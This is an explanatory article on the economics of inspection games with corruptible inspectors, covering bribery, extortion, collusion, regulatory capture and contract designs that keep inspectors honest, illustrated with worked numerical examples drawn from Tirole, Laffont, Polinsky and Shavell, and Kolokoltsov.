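# Corruptible Inspectors, Auditor Collusion and Hierarchical Inspection

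## How does an inspection work, and how can an inspector be corrupted?

In an inspection, one party, the inspector, checks and reports on whether another, the inspectee, follows a rule. Tax officers review returns, accountants audit company books, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for nuclear material, and outside assessors have begun to test AI companies' models. The inspectee often has something to gain from breaking the rule, and the inspector can rarely look at everything. Game theorists have studied this conflict since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned the first serious studies of how to verify a disarmament treaty, according to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004).

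Most work in that tradition assumes the inspector is honest. A separate line of work in economics instead treats inspectors as having interests of their own, so an inspectee who fears a bad report may try to bribe or befriend the inspector. One obvious answer is hierarchical inspection, in which a higher body inspects the work of the lower inspectors, but someone may bribe the higher body's inspectors too.

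### The two-by-two game

The basic model has two players. The inspectee either violates the rule or complies, and the inspector either inspects or does not. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. Suppose a violation brings the inspectee 20. An inspection costs the inspector 5 and always uncovers any violation. If it uncovers one, the inspectee pays a fine of 100 and the inspector earns 50. In each cell below, the inspectee's payoff comes first and the inspector's second.

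| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectee violates | −80, 45 | 20, 0 |
| Inspectee complies | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |

The −80 is the gain of 20 less the fine, and the 45 is the reward less the cost of the visit.

No cell of this table is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the inspectee does best to comply, and the inspector then spends 5 each time to find nothing, so the inspector stops. Without inspections, the inspectee gains by violating, and once violations are common, inspecting is worthwhile again. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes the same circular preferences in a longer version of the game. Each player can exploit any fixed habit in the other, so both have to be unpredictable.

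If an inspection happens with probability *y*, a violation brings the inspectee 20 − 100*y* on average, and compliance brings 0. The inspectee therefore always violates when *y* is below 0.2, never violates when it is above 0.2, and is willing to mix the two only when it is exactly 0.2. If a violation happens with probability *x*, an inspection brings the inspector 50*x* − 5 on average, and staying away brings 0, so the inspector is willing to mix only when *x* is 0.1. The game's one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone, is therefore inspection with probability 0.2 and violation with probability 0.1. In the notation of Ishikawa and Fontanari's *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), the general formulas are *g*/*p* for inspection (gain over fine) and *k*/*r* for violation (inspection cost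 over the inspector's reward).

Over 1,000 rounds, that comes to about 200 inspections and 100 violations, of which the inspector catches 20 and misses 80. The inspector spends 1,000 on inspections and collects 1,000 in rewards. The inspectee gains 2,000 from violations and pays 2,000 in fines, so both break even.

Avenhaus applied a version of the game to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. In theory, the fines there should likewise just cover the cost of the checks, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus thinks this was partly because habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors before the inspectors could check their tickets.

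Paradoxically, the fine does not affect the violation rate in these formulas. Doubling it to 200 still leaves the inspectee violating a tenth of the time. The inspection rate falls instead, from 0.2 to 0.1, because fewer visits are now enough to keep the inspectee indifferent between violating and complying. This result does not hold in Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations of finite populations whose members copy whoever is doing better. In those simulations, high fines tend to eliminate violations, but less intuitively, so do fines barely above the gain.

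### Whose inspector?

In the Munich game, the "inspector" is the transport company, and its payoffs are the company's fares, fines and costs. The game doesn't include a ticket collector who would take a small bribe to look away. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) uses a general version in which the inspector collects the fine and also bears the loss when a violation succeeds, so the inspector's interests match those of the public or a regulator.

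Real inspectors usually work for somebody else. *Optimal contracts for agents who play inspection games*, a project page from the economist Roland Kirstein's chair at Otto-von-Guericke-Universität Magdeburg, criticizes the standard game for not specifying whom the monitor works for. The monitor's payoffs leave out the harm from a violation, and no player pays the reward or receives the fine. Kirstein's project adds a third party, the principal, which could be a regulator, an owner or the public. The inspector works for the principal, who suffers the harm, receives the fine and pays the reward.

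The interests of the principal and the inspector can conflict even before anyone offers a bribe. The principal wants no violations. In the numerical example, the principal could achieve this by publicly committing to inspect with probability 0.21, because a violation would then lose the inspectee 1 on average. In von Stengel's many-period game, an inspector who can commit to a random schedule does secure lawful behaviour for as long as any inspections remain. But inspecting with probability 0.21 in the example costs 1.05 a round and never earns a reward, so an inspector who depends on rewards for catching violations would abandon the policy.

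*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) is an early statement of the three-party problem. The principal is at the top, an agent at the bottom does the work, and a supervisor between them finds out what the principal cannot see. Tirole's examples include an auditor between an acquiring firm and its takeover target, and a defence ministry between a government and its contractors. The problem is easy as long as the principal can monitor every payment, because a wage that does not depend on the report gives the supervisor no reason to lie. But such a wage also gives the supervisor no reason to tell the truth, which matters once the agent can secretly reward the supervisor.

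Tirole gives the example of a production engineer who samples a worker's output for faulty pieces. If the principal has no other evidence of quality, and the engineer and worker can make a private deal, the engineer's reports are worthless at any wage. Tirole describes this as the extreme case. If the principal later gets some evidence of quality, the engineer's pay can depend on it.

In the numerical game, if the inspector honestly reports a violation, the inspectee pays the principal 100 and the principal pays the inspector 50. If the inspector reports nothing, neither payment happens, so any bribe between 50 and 100 leaves both the inspector and the inspectee better off than an honest report would.

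The older literature did include bribery in a limited way. In a game that Michael Maschler published in 1966, as Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe it, a violator can avoid exposure by paying a fraction of the penalty, but that fraction is fixed in advance and the inspector does not bargain over it. In later models, inspectors make choices of their own. In one covered by *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019), firms bribe tax collectors to accept falsified revenue reports, and the collectors choose how corrupt to be.

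### Collusion, capture and extortion

Collusion is an agreement between inspector and inspectee to give the principal a false or incomplete report. *Deterring Bribery with Scotch Hold ’em Poker* (Clausen and Stapenhurst, 2023) gives the example of a developer who values planning permission at a million Czech crowns. The governor will grant it unless an inspector finds evidence of endangered species on the site, and the inspector is willing to cover up the evidence for a bribe. The million is the developer's stake, the amount the inspectee would lose if the inspector reported truthfully.

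An inspectee can also bribe an inspector before the inspector finds anything. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish paying the inspector not to monitor from the usual agreement to misreport a finding. If the inspector never looked, there is no suppressed finding for anyone to discover later.

Capture is a lasting alignment of the inspector with the inspectee's interests, and it can happen without an explicit bribe. Tirole draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of the French tobacco monopoly and a Paris accounting agency, where foremen mostly sided with the employees they supervised and higher levels struggled to learn what went on in the shops. The foremen gained a better climate on the shop floor and less trouble. Regulators who adopt their industry's views are the better-known case. Capture may produce a long run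 of lenient reports without any single false one.

Extortion is an inspector's demand for payment under threat of a false or exaggerated adverse report. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008), in *Bribery vs. extortion*, use traffic police to distinguish it from bribery. A drunk driver who pays an officer to avoid a charge is bribing the officer. An officer who demands money from a driver by threatening to report a red-light violation that never happened is committing extortion. The drunk driver gains from the deal and so has good reason to keep it secret, while the innocent driver would be glad to see the officer exposed.

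Khalil and colleagues regard extortion as worse than bribery for compliance. A bribe costs the violator something, whereas extortion takes money from people who complied. Suppose the inspector in the numerical game reports a violation on every visit, whatever the facts. The inspectee then pays 100 per visit either way, but only a violator also gets the 20, so violating becomes the better choice at any rate of inspection.

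### What the inspectee can offer

A side payment is anything of value that someone gives for a favourable report. Cash is the obvious form and probably the clumsiest, since a principal who learns of it has good evidence of a deal. The other forms look like ordinary business:

- Renewed fees. Where the audited firm chooses and pays its own auditor (the auditee-pays model), it can reward a mild report just by keeping the auditor on.
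- Consulting work or other business, which the company buys from the same firm that inspects it.
- A later job. Tirole notes that defence contractors gave jobs to civil servants they had dealt with, and that a contractor could always say it wanted the person's talent.
- Continued access to premises, staff or data. Some inspectors cannot work without it, and an inspectee who controls the door can open it less often after a harsh report.

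The principal may see any of these happen and still be unable to prove that it was payment for anything. Secrecy also creates a problem for the parties, because no court will enforce the bargain. An inspector who goes easy on a company this year has to trust it to return the favour next year. Tirole argues that a long relationship between the two commonly holds such bargains together, while a sense of honour or social custom does so in shorter relationships.

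### Honest error and unconscious bias

A wrong report does not prove that an inspector is corrupt. Honest inspectors also miss violations and raise false alarms, and game theorists have long included both kinds of error in their models. Inspectees make mistakes too. A passenger who has left a monthly ticket at home looks just like a fare-dodger, though Avenhaus finds that allowing for such passengers changes the results of the Munich game very little.

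The numerical game can be adjusted to include missed violations. Suppose an inspection uncovers a violation only four times in five. The inspectee is then indifferent when 20 = 0.8 × 100 × *y*, which raises the inspection rate from 0.2 to 0.25. The same correction on the inspector's side raises the violation rate from 0.1 to 0.125. This outcome is worse, but a principal who knows the error rate can plan for it. Bribery is harder to plan for because honest misses should occur about as often whether the inspectee has much or little to lose, while bought ones will cluster where the stake is large enough to make a bribe worth paying.

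Unconscious bias towards a client is harder to classify. An auditor who has spent years working with a company's managers may read a doubtful valuation their way and sincerely believe that reading. The report then favours the inspectee, as it would if the auditor had been bribed, but the auditor has made no deal and is hiding nothing. In practice there is no sharp line between this bias and capture, and an outsider often can't tell which is at work. The distinction still matters for remedies, because a heavy penalty for lying may deter an auditor who is tempted to lie but has little effect on one who thinks the report is true.

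### Hard and soft information

What a corrupt inspector can do depends on whether the evidence is hard or soft. Hard information is evidence that an inspector can hide but cannot forge. In the drink-driving example of Khalil and colleagues, an officer can ignore a tainted blood sample but cannot create one. Soft information is a judgement or claim that no one else can verify, so an inspector can invent it as well as hide it. An officer's unsupported claim that a car ran a red light is soft information, but a camera at the junction would provide hard evidence.

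An inspector with only hard information can take bribes from the guilty in return for not reporting them. One who deals in soft information can also extort the innocent by threatening to report them. For example, a police officer can extort a driver by falsely claiming that he ran a red light, but threatening him with a fake blood test usually wouldn't work.

Evidence that is hard when the inspector acts alone can become soft when the inspectee helps. An officer and a drunk driver who work together, for example, can easily swap in somebody else's clean sample. Khalil and colleagues build their model on this asymmetry, and they also see it in financial auditing, where the audited firm can help the auditor draw favourable samples.

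Their model also shows that an inspector who holds proof that someone did the work properly can threaten to hide it. The threat is credible whenever the inspector earns more by reporting "nothing conclusive" than by reporting the truth. A principal can accidentally create this incentive by paying inspectors for inconclusive reports so that they have no reason to forge favorable ones.

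## When does a bribe pay, and what does it do to compliance?

Suppose an inspector has just found a violation. The fine *F* is still 100, but the inspector's reward for an honest report, *r*, is now 10 instead of 50. If the inspector and inspectee make a deal, it is discovered with probability *q* = 0.1. The inspectee then owes the fine plus an extra penalty *m* of 50, and the inspector owes a penalty *P* of 200.

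An honest report costs the inspectee 100. A bribe costs its own amount plus a one-in-ten chance of paying 150, so the inspectee will pay anything up to 85. The inspector gives up the reward of 10 and takes a one-in-ten chance of losing 200, so anything above 30 is worth accepting. Any bribe between 30 and 85 therefore leaves both of them better off. In general, collusion pays when

(1 − *q*)*F* > *r* + *q*(*m* + *P*).

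The left side is the part of the fine that the pair can expect to avoid, and the right side is what they give up or risk by avoiding it. Here the left side is 90 and the right side is 35, which leaves 55 to share. Polinsky and Shavell (2001) derive an equivalent condition in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*.

If the two have equal bargaining power, they split the 55 evenly, and the bribe is

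*b* = ½[(1 − *q*)*F* − *qm* + *qP* + *r*] = 57.5.

The inspector gains 37.5 on average from taking the bribe, after allowing for the risk of punishment, compared with 10 from honesty. The violator's expected cost is the bribe of 57.5 plus 15 for the risk of exposure, or 72.5. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the inspector has to return the bribe if it is exposed. The bribe would then be about 63.9, but the violator's expected cost would still be 72.5.

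### Why a bribe still deters

A violator who bribes the inspector still loses 72.5 at each inspection, so the bribe works like a smaller fine paid to the inspector. Deterring a violation worth 20 then requires raising the inspection rate from 0.20 to 20/72.5, or about 0.28, which is roughly 76 more inspections in every 1,000 rounds.

The size of the discount depends on who bargains better, and a higher bribe deters violations more. An inspector who can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand will ask for 85. The violator's expected cost is then 100, and deterrence is as strong as with an honest inspector, although the inspector keeps the bribe. If the inspectee can name the price instead, the bribe is 30, the expected cost is 45, and the necessary inspection rate is 0.44.

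Polinsky and Shavell give a larger example with a fine of $10,000 and an 11% chance of detection. Honest enforcement deters anyone who would gain less than $1,100 from the offence. If enforcers accept a bribe equal to 70% of the fine, the threshold falls to $770. The enforcers also extort money from innocent people, which lowers the threshold by another $231 to $539, less than half its original level.

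### Raising the fine

Two changes would stop collusion in the numerical example. If *r* reached 65, the inspector would have no reason to deal. If *q* reached about 0.26, the risk of exposure would use up the whole surplus. (What such rewards cost, and what new problems they create, is the subject of the next section.)

Raising the fine, the more obvious response, makes collusion harder to stop but still deters violations. If *F* doubles to 200, the violator will pay more to avoid the fine, so the bribe rises from 57.5 to 102.5 and the surplus to be shared from 55 to 145. The reward needed to prevent collusion rises from 65 to 155, and the necessary exposure rate is 0.42. The violator's expected cost also rises, from 72.5 to 127.5. The higher fine deters less than it would with an honest inspector, because each extra 100 on the fine adds only 55 to the expected cost. Chang, Lai and Yang,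 in *Casual police corruption and the economics of crime*, describe the same pattern in an earlier model by Bowles and Garoupa, where corruption weakens the effect of higher fines without reversing it.

Cutting the fine would be a poor way to fight bribery. If the fine in the example were below about 39, no bribe would be worth the risk, but violators would then lose less than 39 per inspection instead of 72.5.

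Penalties for the bribe itself also affect its size. Raising *P* makes the inspector demand compensation for the greater risk. Wilson and Damania (2003), in *Corruption, Political Competition and Environmental Policy*, find this in a model of a polluting firm that bribes an inspector to under-report its emissions. As long as the deal remains worthwhile, a heavier fine on the inspector can lead to a larger bribe. A principal who sees bribes growing can't tell from that alone whether enforcement is getting worse.

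### What can spoil the deal

The condition above assumes that the parties make every deal that would benefit both, but Polinsky and Shavell give reasons why they may not. An inspector who has taken the money can come back and threaten to report the violation anyway, and an inspectee who expects this will not pay. The inspectee can also threaten to expose the inspector unless some of the bribe is returned. The parties can avoid both problems by leaving no evidence of the violation or the payment. An inspector who wants more bribes in future also has a reason to keep the deal, because breaking it would damage the inspector's reputation.

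Haggling can also fail if the inspector overestimates the inspectee's wealth and demands too much, which may lead to an honest report that neither wanted. Hiding a payment costs money too, so Aidt's *Economic Analysis of Corruption* (2003) assumes that only part of what a firm pays reaches the tax collector.

### When the inspector decides how hard to look

The discussion so far assumes that the inspector has already found the violation. But looking for violations takes effort, and the prospect of a bribe can be one reason to make it. *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995) studies a polluting factory and an inspector who monitors it and might take a bribe. It asks how a society that cares about pollution, corruption and the effort spent on enforcement should pay the inspector. It finds that a heavier penalty for corruption may increase pollution.

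The two-by-two game from the previous section produces the same effect. The inspector randomises only when the expected return from a visit equals its cost of 5. For an honest inspector with a reward of 10, this requires violations in half of all rounds, compared with only 13% for a corrupt inspector who nets 37.5 from each violation. Raising *P* reduces the corrupt inspector's net gain, so violations must be more frequent before a visit is worth its cost.

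| Penalty on inspector (*P*) | Bribe | Violator's expected cost | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Bribes per 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57.5 | 72.5 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 37 |
| 400 | 67.5 | 82.5 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 44 |
| 700 | 82.5 | 97.5 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 82 |
| 800 | none | 100 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |

Bribes become larger and more common as *P* rises to 750, and stop once it passes that level. This fits Wilson and Damania's summary of Mookherjee and Png, in which large increases in penalties generally reduce corruption but smaller ones may increase it. Aidt draws a similar lesson about pay from Mookherjee and Png. A higher wage leads some inspectors to stop taking bribes, but the rest may demand larger ones to compensate for the risk of losing a better-paid job, so the total paid in bribes can rise.

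Violations are most common in the last row of the table, where there is no bribery. Mookherjee and Png nevertheless find that bribery is an inefficient way to get an inspector to monitor, and that society should wipe it out. The example suggests why. Raising the reward to 65 also ends bribery, but it cuts violations to 5/65, or about 8%, because the reward now gives the inspector a reason to monitor without bribes.

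The perverse effect disappears if an employer fixes the number of visits and can check that they happen. A higher *P* then only raises the violator's expected cost. The effect matters most where inspectors choose how closely to look, which is probably the usual case, since counting visits is much easier for a supervisor than measuring attention.

Spengler (2012), in *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game*, cites Marjit and Shi's *On Controlling Crime with Corrupt Officials* (1998) for the difficulty of controlling crime when everyone involved can strike a deal. Spengler groups their model with Mookherjee and Png's because in both, an offender bargains with an official over a bribe, and the chance of detection depends on the choices of people in the model.

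Corrupt inspectors cannot deter the most profitable violations. In the numerical example, a violator who can bribe loses only 72.5 even if inspected in every round, so no inspection rate will deter a violation worth 80. Honest inspectors could deter it by visiting a little more than 80% of the time. If the inspectee has all the bargaining power, corrupt inspectors cannot deter any violation worth more than 45.

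### Client, official and inspector

So far, the chance of exposure, *q*, has been a fixed number. In Spengler's game, it depends on a third player, an inspector. A client chooses whether to bribe an official, the official chooses whether to return the favour (by awarding a contract, say), and the inspector chooses whether to investigate them. Only the official can be bribed in this game.

The official keeps the bribe whether or not they return the favour. To give them a reason to return it, Spengler adds a bonus, which might represent future business or a social norm. The inspector prefers not to investigate when there is no bribe, and gains more from catching a bribe when the official has returned the favour than when they have not.

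Suppose the favour is worth 100 to the client, the bribe is 30, and the client's penalty is 50. The official's bonus is 10 and the penalty for returning the favour is 50. In the equilibrium where all three players randomise, the official must be indifferent, so the inspection rate is 10/50, or 0.2. The client must also be indifferent, so 40% of bribes succeed, since 0.4 × 100 = 30 + 0.2 × 50. Suppose also that the inspector gains 40 by investigating a completed deal and 10 by investigating an unreturned bribe, and loses 5 by investigating when nothing has happened. The client then offers a bribe 18.5% of the time, and 7.4% of rounds end in a completed deal.

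Doubling the client's penalty to 100 raises the rate of completed deals to 8.3%, even though the client offers bribes less often, 16.7% of the time. The inspection rate stays at 0.2 because it depends only on the official's payoffs. The client will keep offering bribes only if more of them succeed, so the official's rate of returning favours has to rise to 50%. If the official's penalty doubles instead, the rate of completed deals falls to 6.9%.

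Spengler concludes that the law should punish officials as heavily as possible for returning favours, and clients as lightly as possible. Earlier work by Johann Graf Lambsdorff and Mathias Nell, who treated the chance of detection as fixed, had recommended severe penalties for bribing as well as for returning favours.

A mixed equilibrium is a weak basis for these policy conclusions. The calculation identifies the rates at which nobody would want to change, but it does not explain how people would reach them, and no official returns more favours in order to keep clients interested. The result is also fragile, because if the official always returns the favour, the game becomes the ordinary two-player one, where a heavier penalty on the client reduces inspections and does not change bribery. Spengler (2014), in the doctoral thesis *Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption*, adds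 that if the inspector's reward rises in step with the client's penalty, the perverse effect disappears and the amount of corruption stays the same.

The thesis also reports a pilot experiment in which subjects played a simplified version of the game. Each of the two sessions had a baseline treatment, a treatment with a higher penalty on the official, and a treatment with a higher penalty on the client. The theory predicted that the higher penalty on the official would reduce corruption and the higher penalty on the client would increase it, but corruption fell in both treatments.

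On average, bribe offers and returned favours each moved in the direction the theory predicted, but by different amounts, so the theory got their combined effect on completed deals wrong. Individual players' choices revealed very little. Subjects in the first session had pen and paper and took longer, which Spengler thinks helped them play closer to the equilibrium. The pilot was too small to settle the matter, but this one test of the perverse prediction went against it. An experiment by Christoph Engel, Sebastian Goerg and Gaoneng Yu, which the thesis reviews, also found more corrupt deals when bribers faced lighter punishment. The model does not justify cutting penalties for bribers.

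### Many small violators

People in Spengler's laboratory struggled to calculate an equilibrium, and real firms may not try. *Inspection—Corruption Game of Illegal Logging and Other Violations* (Kolokoltsov, 2021) assumes instead that firms copy those that are doing better. Many small firms face one local inspector. An honest inspector fines the violators they find, while a corrupt one takes a share of the violators' illegal gains. A central authority, assumed to be honest, makes one random check of its own. If it finds a firm that has already paid a bribe, the inspector loses the bribe, pays a fine and moves to a worse job.

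When few firms violate, the random check will probably pick an innocent one, so taking bribes is safe. The inspector takes them, violating is profitable, and other firms copy the violators. As violations become more common, the check is more likely to expose the inspector, who eventually does better by being honest. Kolokoltsov calls this point the corruption frontier. Beyond it, firms pay fines instead of bribes, and violations decline. For a wide range of parameters, the population settles on the frontier itself. It cannot settle at zero violations, because corruption is safest there.

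In Kolokoltsov's example there are 20 firms, the bribe is a quarter of the illegal gain, and exposure costs the inspector $5,000 in salary. Bribery therefore pays only when the illegal gain exceeds $20,000. If the inspector's fine equals the bribe, the frontier is at 40% of firms when each violation brings in $100,000, and at only 49% when each brings in $1 million. But the average illegal gain across all firms rises from $40,000 to $490,000, and a proportional fine does not stop it from growing further.

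Kolokoltsov's remedy is a fine that grows with the square of the bribe. If the fine is 0.0001 times the square, the frontier falls from 23% of firms at a gain of $100,000 to about 4% at $1 million. The average illegal gain rises from about $23,000 to $38,000, and it can never exceed $40,000. Aidt's survey cites a similar, older result by Susan Rose-Ackerman, that penalties can encourage corruption if the expected punishment grows more slowly than the bribe. Actual fines are often proportional. *On Effective Fine Functions for Inspection—Corruption Games (Evolutionary Approach)* (Kolokoltsov and Vetchinnikov, 2023) reports that Russian fines for tax avoidance are usually 20% or 40% of the amount, and that fines for corruption are sometimes 10 to 20 times the bribe.

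Their paper also corrects the earlier model, which used one of its probabilities inconsistently, and examines which bribes can last. In the new model, the central authority catches each violator with a fixed probability, so whether bribery pays no longer depends on how many firms violate. This weakens the case for squaring in particular. In the model's simplest version, any fine that grows faster than the bribe puts a limit on corruption. They expect the square to regain its special role when the authority looks harder as violations spread, or when the inspector takes bribes from only some of the violators.

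A stable bribe must cover the inspector's risk and still leave the violation profitable. Suppose the authority catches 5% of violators, a violator's fine equals the illegal gain, the inspector's fine is ten times the bribe, and the salary loss is again $5,000. The inspector then needs at least $556 per bribe, which is under 3% of a $20,000 gain. If the authority caught more than one violator in eleven, no bribe would cover the inspector's risk.

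Kolokoltsov and Vetchinnikov conclude that the inspector's most profitable share usually lies somewhere in the middle of the stable range, because asking for more deters violators, but this is doubtful. If the local inspector finds half of violations when they are rare and all of them when every firm violates, their formula puts the best share in this example at about 5%, but it also implies that more than 100% of firms violate at that share. When the number of violators is capped at the number of firms, every firm violates until the inspector asks for about 90% of the gain, and the inspector does best by asking for roughly that much.

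## What does it cost to keep an inspector honest?

To end collusion in the running example, the principal had to pay the inspector a reward of 65 for each reported violation. The fine is 100, so the principal keeps 35, although an inspector who would not take bribes would have reported the same violations for a salary alone. Most work on how to avoid paying the 65 starts from Tirole's three-party model.

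### Tirole's model

According to Khalil and colleagues, the inspector in the final, 1986 version of Tirole's paper on hierarchies finds either hard evidence, good or bad, or nothing conclusive.

A simplified case follows the set-up of Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*. Everyone is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average gains. A government buys from a contractor whose costs are equally likely to be low or high. The contractor knows which, but the government does not. To guarantee supply, the government must offer terms that a high-cost contractor would accept, and these give a low-cost contractor an extra profit of 40. An inspector finds proof of the true costs half the time. If the government sees proof of low costs, it cuts its price and saves the 40, so the contractor's stake is 40.

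| Contractor's costs | Inspector finds | Inspector can report | Contractor's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Proof | Proof or nothing | 40 |
| Low | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| High | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| High | Proof | Proof or nothing | 0 |

The contractor learns what the inspector found, but the government sees only the inspector's report, so the payments it promises can depend only on that report. After the government sets these payments, the inspector and the contractor may make a side contract, a secret agreement on what to report and what to pay for it. Models usually assume that both sides keep this agreement as if a court enforced it. Real agreements are less reliable, so the models describe collusion at its most effective.

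Bribery is a problem only in the top row. A high-cost contractor earns no extra profit whatever the report is, and an inspector who found nothing has no evidence to hide in return for a bribe.

A bribe usually loses value on its way to the inspector. It exposes both parties to punishment, and an official who receives lavish entertainment would often rather have the money. Suppose each unit that the contractor spends is worth 0.8 to the inspector. If the contractor would spend up to 40 to hide the proof, the bribe is worth at most 32 to the inspector, so the principal must pay at least 32 for an honest report. The principal keeps 8 of the 40. In Laffont and Tirole's notation, the reward is the contractor's stake (40) divided by 1 + λ, where λ is the extra cost of getting one unit of value to the inspector (0.25 here).

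In this model, the government never gains by offering a smaller reward and tolerating bribes. Suppose the reward is only 10, and the inspector and contractor agree on a bribe of 30. The inspector ends up with 24 and the contractor with 10, while the government overpays by the full 40. Since the government can foresee this, it could instead promise the inspector 24 for proof of low costs and leave the contractor a profit of 10 when the proof comes in. Both would end up with what the bribe would have given them. The contractor would then gain only 30 by hiding the proof, and a bribe of 30 is worth only 24 to the inspector, so no bribe could leave both better off. The government would pay 34 instead of 40, saving the 6 that is lost when the bribe is paid.

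The same substitution works for any bribe the contractor might pay. A principal can therefore find the best contract by looking only at collusion-proof ones, under which the inspector and inspectee together gain nothing from a false report. The cheapest such contract here pays the inspector 32 and leaves the contractor no extra profit, because each unit of extra profit would cost the government 1 and lower the inspector's reward by only 0.8.

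The substitution can fail when the bribe comes from someone the government doesn't pay, such as a residents' group. Laffont and Tirole estimate that raising a dollar in taxes costs the US economy about 30 cents on top of the dollar. If the group could pay the inspector at a lower extra cost per dollar, tolerating its bribes might be better.

The government pays the 32 only when costs are low and the inspector can prove it. That happens in a quarter of contracts, so the average cost is 8 per contract. A risk-neutral inspector would accept a salary 8 lower for the chance of the reward, and the government would then lose nothing to collusion. But Tirole's inspector is risk-averse and would want compensation for such uncertain pay, while Laffont and Tirole's inspector has to earn a minimum income whatever happens. In both models, keeping the inspector honest costs the government money because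 the inspector can't or won't bear the risk.

The reward has to be higher if the contractor can pay the inspector not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel find that preventing this takes a wider gap between the pay for a report with evidence and the pay for an empty one. Suppose looking costs the inspector 3 and succeeds half the time. A low-cost contractor expects to lose 20 from an inspection, so it is willing to pay 20 to prevent one, and that bribe is worth 16 to the inspector. With a reward of 32, looking brings the inspector an average of only 13 after the cost, so the inspector takes the bribe. A reward of 38 would stop this, but the government would then keep only 2 of the 40. The problem almost disappears when looking is cheap and usually succeeds. With a cost of 0.5 and a success rate of 90%, a reward of about 32.6 is enough.

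### Lowering the stake

The government can also reduce the stake of 40 itself. The stake exists because the government wants even a high-cost contractor to work at cutting costs, and has to pay for that effort.

Suppose the government orders 16 units, and a high-cost contractor's costs start 4 per unit higher than a low-cost contractor's. Either type can cut the cost of each unit by *e* through effort that costs it *e*²/2 in total. A cut of 12 takes effort worth 72, so the government pays a high-cost contractor 72 to make it. A low-cost contractor can reach the same final cost with a cut of 8, which takes effort worth 32. It pretends to have high costs, collects the 72 and keeps 40.

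A cut of 16 would be the most efficient, because the last bit of effort would then cost exactly what it saves. But asking high-cost contractors for more effort also raises a low-cost contractor's profit, so with an honest inspector the best cut is 12. If the inspector is corruptible, a larger stake also requires a larger reward, so the best cut falls to 8.8. This lowers the stake to 27.2 and the reward to about 21.8. The government saves about 5.8 per contract on profits and rewards, and loses about 4.5 because high-cost contractors make less effort.

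Economists call such contracts low-powered, because the contractor gains less by cutting costs. The extreme case is a cost-plus contract, under which the buyer reimburses every expense. The contractor then gains nothing by lying about its costs and has no reason to bribe anyone, but it also has no reason to economise.

Tirole explains bureaucratic rules in a similar way. A foreman may have no authority to excuse a worker's absence, even when only the foreman knows the excuse is good. The rule wastes this knowledge, but it also keeps workers from buying the foreman's permission.

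### A theory of regulatory capture

Laffont and Tirole used this reasoning to explain regulatory capture in a 1991 paper. Twenty years earlier, the economist George Stigler had argued that regulation mainly serves the regulated industry, because a few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of consumers who each have little at stake. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress is the principal, a regulatory agency is the inspector and a monopoly is the inspectee. The agency has the time and expertise to learn the monopoly's costs, and Congress depends on what the agency reports.

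On this account, most of the damage comes from what Congress does to prevent capture, which includes paying the agency for adverse findings and weakening the firm's incentives. Only a small part comes from visible capture, such as a regulator's later job in the industry. The preventive measures raise prices and may also hurt the firm. In the numerical case, a low-cost firm whose cost stays secret earns 27.2 instead of 40, so it would be better off if Congress knew that the firm could not bribe anyone.

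The theory also gives a new answer to who has influence. An agency with hard evidence can only hide it, so the groups with power are those that benefit when Congress is ignorant, such as people living near a polluting factory. Congress orders less output when it is unsure of the firm's costs, which reduces pollution, so the residents and the firm both want the agency to keep quiet. If the residents organise better, the firm's profit can rise, provided Congress can't shut the factory. But if the issue is how much pollution the firm should clean up, the same residents want Congress to know how little the clean-up costs, so they lose their influence. Consumers who want high output have no influence in either case, however much they would pay.

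The paper offers no data to test these predictions, and it assumes a benevolent Congress, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification because lobbyists try to influence Congress too. Their model also fixes the discount on side payments, although firms can choose the cheapest way to pay. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a firm may prefer to offer regulators future jobs instead of hidden payments, because its public record of hiring lenient regulators makes the promise believable. If jobs raised the value of a side payment from 0.8 to 0.95, the reward for honesty would have to rise from 32 to 38. De Chiara and Schwarz find that allowing or forbidding such jobs according to what the regulator reported is usually more efficient than a blanket ban.

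### High wages and forfeitable bonds

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, suggest paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere and dismissing those who take bribes. Under this older proposal, inspectors earn no reward for their reports but would lose a well-paid job if they took a bribe.

The necessary sum can be large. In the running example, where one bribe in ten is detected and an honest report earns 10, exposure had to cost the inspector 750 before bribery stopped. A fine of 750 would be enough, but the inspector may not have the money, and *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* points out that ideas of fairness and constitutional limits restrict governments to punishments that fit the crime. Dismissal from a well-paid job avoids both difficulties because the inspector loses future pay.

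Becker and Stigler work out the wages backwards from the end of a career. Suppose the inspector serves for two years and the interest rate is 5%. In the second year, the job has to pay a premium of 750 over the inspector's next best option, perhaps as a pension. An inspector caught in the first year would also lose this premium, so the first-year premium can be as low as 36, roughly a year's interest on 750. To recover the premiums, the government can charge new inspectors an entrance fee of 750. The fee works as a bond, which honest inspectors get back with interest and dishonest ones forfeit.

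The rarer detection is, the more exposure has to cost the inspector. If only one bribe in a hundred comes to light, it has to cost 8,850, almost 90 times the fine that the violator is trying to avoid. A reward, by contrast, never needs to exceed 100, because no violator will pay more than that to avoid a fine of 100. With the original penalty of 200, a reward of 96.5 is enough even when only one bribe in a hundred is detected.

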